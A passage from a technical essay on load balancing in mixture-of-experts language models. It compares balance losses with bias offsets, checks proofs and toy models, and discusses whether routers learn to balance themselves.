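These results show the fall in the reward-model curve but hardly any of the rise before it. That may be because the model had already been trained with a balance loss, so its experts had little left to gain from balancing. By contrast, when Shazeer and colleagues trained models from scratch, the first penalty produced a large gain, followed by a plateau.

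When Hou and Yurtsever trained models from scratch with the balance loss, perplexity was best at a coefficient of 0.0001 and balance was best at 0.1, the highest value they tried. With offsets, the best perplexity came at a stronger setting than the best balance. They conclude that even load and good prediction compete, because no method achieved both its best perplexity and its best balance at the same setting. The evidence is weak for offsets, since perplexity hardly varied across the settings that worked.

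A toy problem with a known answer gives a clearer picture. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, generated data from six clusters, each with its own linear rule, and fitted 16 experts to them. They measured the effective number of experts in use,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar\rho_i^{\,2}}$$

where $\bar\rho_i$ is expert i's average routing probability. Four experts with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as 1.9 effective experts, and four with equal shares count as 4. With six equally common clusters and no balancing penalty, the model used 6.1 effective experts and recovered the true distribution in all 20 runs. With a penalty of strength 0.1, it used about 7.0 and still always succeeded. At strengths of 0.4 and above, it used more experts but succeeded in less than half of the runs.

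Candocia and colleagues conclude that higher utilization is not a proxy for better training. This holds in their example, where 16 experts can't be divided evenly among six equally common clusters, so a model that fits the data perfectly can't use all its experts equally. The unpenalized models could also be pruned to about six experts without losing accuracy, while the strongly balanced ones needed nearly all 16.

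Balancing has the opposite effect in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*. In its toy case with an external push towards one of two experts, weak balancing penalties barely changed the load, but stronger ones reduced both the imbalance and the error. The target has two equal halves, so an even split of the work is best. Balancing therefore seems to help when it moves the router towards a useful division of the work and to hurt when it moves the router past one. Ordinary text has far more than six kinds of content, so the toy result with six kinds probably overstates the harm to language models.

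Another important difference is that a language model trained on a reward model's scores has no direct access to real quality, while a mixture-of-experts model trains on its prediction loss throughout, alongside any balance loss. This limits how much balancing can damage prediction unnoticed, but it doesn't protect specialization, which neither loss measures. Hou and Yurtsever found that mutual information fell each time they raised the coefficient, from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 0.4, but none of these sweeps tested whether the experts became easier to replace.

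### Offsets as prices

Bias-based balancing takes the balancing rule out of the training loss. Han and Zhong explain it as a way of solving an assignment problem. Let $s_{t,i}$ be the router's score for expert i on token t, and let $x_{t,i}$ be 1 if the token uses that expert and 0 otherwise. With T tokens, N experts and k active per token, the problem is

$$\max_x \sum_{t,i} s_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{t,i}=k, \qquad \sum_t x_{t,i}=\frac{kT}{N}$$

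The offsets make underused experts more likely to be chosen and overused ones less likely, until the load is even. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for expert A, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for expert B. With one active expert per token, all four go to A. Each update then raises B's offset by 0.001 and lowers A's by 0.001, so B gains 0.002 on A. The fourth token switches to B after about 100 updates, when B's offset exceeds A's by more than 0.2, and the third after about 200. The load is now even, and the offsets stop changing. The two tokens that moved were those whose scores favored A least, and the total score without offsets is 2.4, the highest possible for an even split.

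Han and Zhong prove that if the scores never change and the steps are small enough, the load of each of the N experts eventually comes within N − 1 tokens of the target and stays there. With the 64 experts and the target of 24,576 tokens each in their experiments, the error would be at most 0.3%.

But to be "small enough", the step must be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' gaps, where a token's gap is the difference between its scores for two given experts. The gaps lie between −1 and 1, so at least two of the 262,144 tokens in a batch must have gaps within 0.000008 of each other. The step would therefore have to be below 0.000004, but the usual value is 0.001. The proof explains which way offsets move tokens, but its guarantee doesn't cover the step sizes developers use.

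In a second analysis, the scores vary randomly and the steps shrink over time. The total excess loss over the best fixed offsets then grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps. The analysis assumes that tokens' scores are independent and that each expert's distribution of scores stays the same. Han and Zhong found fairly stable distributions in their training runs, but stability doesn't establish independence, and tokens from the same document tend to share a subject.

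Both analyses also use the router's scores to measure how good a match is. Offsets preserve the router's preferences as far as an even load allows, but the scores and the solution would not change if every expert in the layer were identical.

Removing the balance loss does remove one conflict. Hou and Yurtsever explain that with a balance loss, training settles where the balancing gradient cancels the prediction gradient, so some imbalance must remain if prediction persistently favours uneven load. An offset keeps changing as long as the imbalance lasts, so it can enforce balance more strictly.

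However, offsets affect training as well as selection, because they change which tokens each expert learns from. In the experiment on code, even with the offsets set to zero, mutual information was lower (0.110) than in the model trained without balancing (0.137). But offsets kept more routing information than a balance loss strong enough to make the load nearly as even.

### Can routers balance themselves?

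If routers learned to balance load by themselves, developers could relax the external pressure. Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, reports something like this, using a model of routing as a congestion game, in which experts become less attractive as they get busier. In equilibrium, expert i's load is

$$\mu_i \propto e^{\,q_i-\gamma\mu_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the expert's quality, estimated by its average router score, and γ is the strength of the pressure to avoid busy experts. Mouzouni estimated γ at 20 points in OLMoE's training. It rose from about 14 to between 36 and 39 after 30,000 to 40,000 steps, stayed at 24 to 28 between steps 100,000 and 400,000, and fell to 8.5 by the end.

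Mouzouni interprets this as the router being optimized mainly for balance early in training and later for quality at the expense of balance. The final value is also 13 times the 0.64 that the balance loss supplies in this model. Mouzouni takes this to mean that training has built most of the balancing into the router.

The estimate of γ can be high even when there is no pressure to balance. Suppose 60% of tokens have scores of 5 for expert A and 0 for expert B, the other 40% have the reverse, and each token goes to its higher-scoring expert. The average scores are 3 and 2, and the loads are 0.6 and 0.4. Fitting the formula gives γ ≈ 3, although load has no effect on this router's choices. Averaging the scores hides the fact that different tokens have different top-scoring experts, and the fit raises γ to compensate.

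Mouzouni's own comparison suggests that this matters in practice. When tokens were sorted into four groups by router score, a plain softmax for each group, with no congestion term, predicted the loads better than the congestion game (error 0.133 versus 0.146). The factor of 13 is also hard to interpret, because the balance loss acts on the router's weights at every step and its effects accumulate over more than a million steps.

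Mouzouni acknowledges that the quality estimates come from the same router whose loads they are used to explain, but argues that the changes over time are still real because the method is the same at every checkpoint. The rise and fall persisted with other ways of estimating quality, and a similar pattern appeared in OpenMoE-8B. So something about the routing changes during training, but it may be how much expert preferences vary between tokens rather than how strongly the router avoids busy experts.

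Removing the balancing rule is a more direct test. When Hou and Yurtsever continued training OLMoE on its earlier data mixture without any balancing, MaxVio was 1.14 towards the end of 16,500 steps, compared with 1.09 with the balance loss. After they switched the data to code, MaxVio rose to 5.76. So a trained router can stay about as balanced as before for some time without enforcement, as long as the text doesn't change much.

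A new router is less likely to manage this. In the bifurcation model, selecting an expert raises its score by an amount a, while all scores decay at a rate c. With two experts and a softmax temperature T (lower values make the router more decisive), the difference y between their scores changes as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\tanh\!\left(\frac{y}{2T}\right)-c\,y$$

Equal load is stable only if the reinforcement a is at most 2cT. With c and T both equal to 1, a reinforcement of 1 lets any small imbalance die out, while a reinforcement of 3 makes it grow until one expert receives about 93% of tokens. The model leaves out what the experts learn, so it can't predict the threshold in real training. But OLMoE's developers saw a milder version of both tendencies when they trained without a balance loss: the measured imbalance rose sharply at first, then slowly declined over the next few billion tokens.

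### Regulating what experts do

A balancing rule could depend on what experts compute instead of how many tokens they receive. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proposes losses of this kind and proves that they are compatible with balance. The proof shows that even if experts are strongly orthogonal, there are router directions that send an equal share of the tokens to each expert. It doesn't show that training will find those directions or that the equal shares will correspond to useful divisions of the text.

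Directly measuring each expert's function would take much more compute than counting the tokens it receives. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, so testing the removal of each one on a single batch would take 1,024 additional partial or full passes through the model. Developers could reduce the compute by testing a few experts at a time on small samples, but they would easily miss experts that matter only for rare tokens.

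If training optimized the result of a removal test, that result would become a proxy too. A model could score well by making each expert indispensable for reasons unrelated to specialization, much like the three "super experts" in Qwen3-30B, whose removal disrupts attention throughout the model. A rule that rewarded specific harm, such as worse predictions about chemistry but not about law, would be harder to game this way. But someone would have to choose the categories in advance, and the evidence on finer features suggests that subjects are often the wrong categories.
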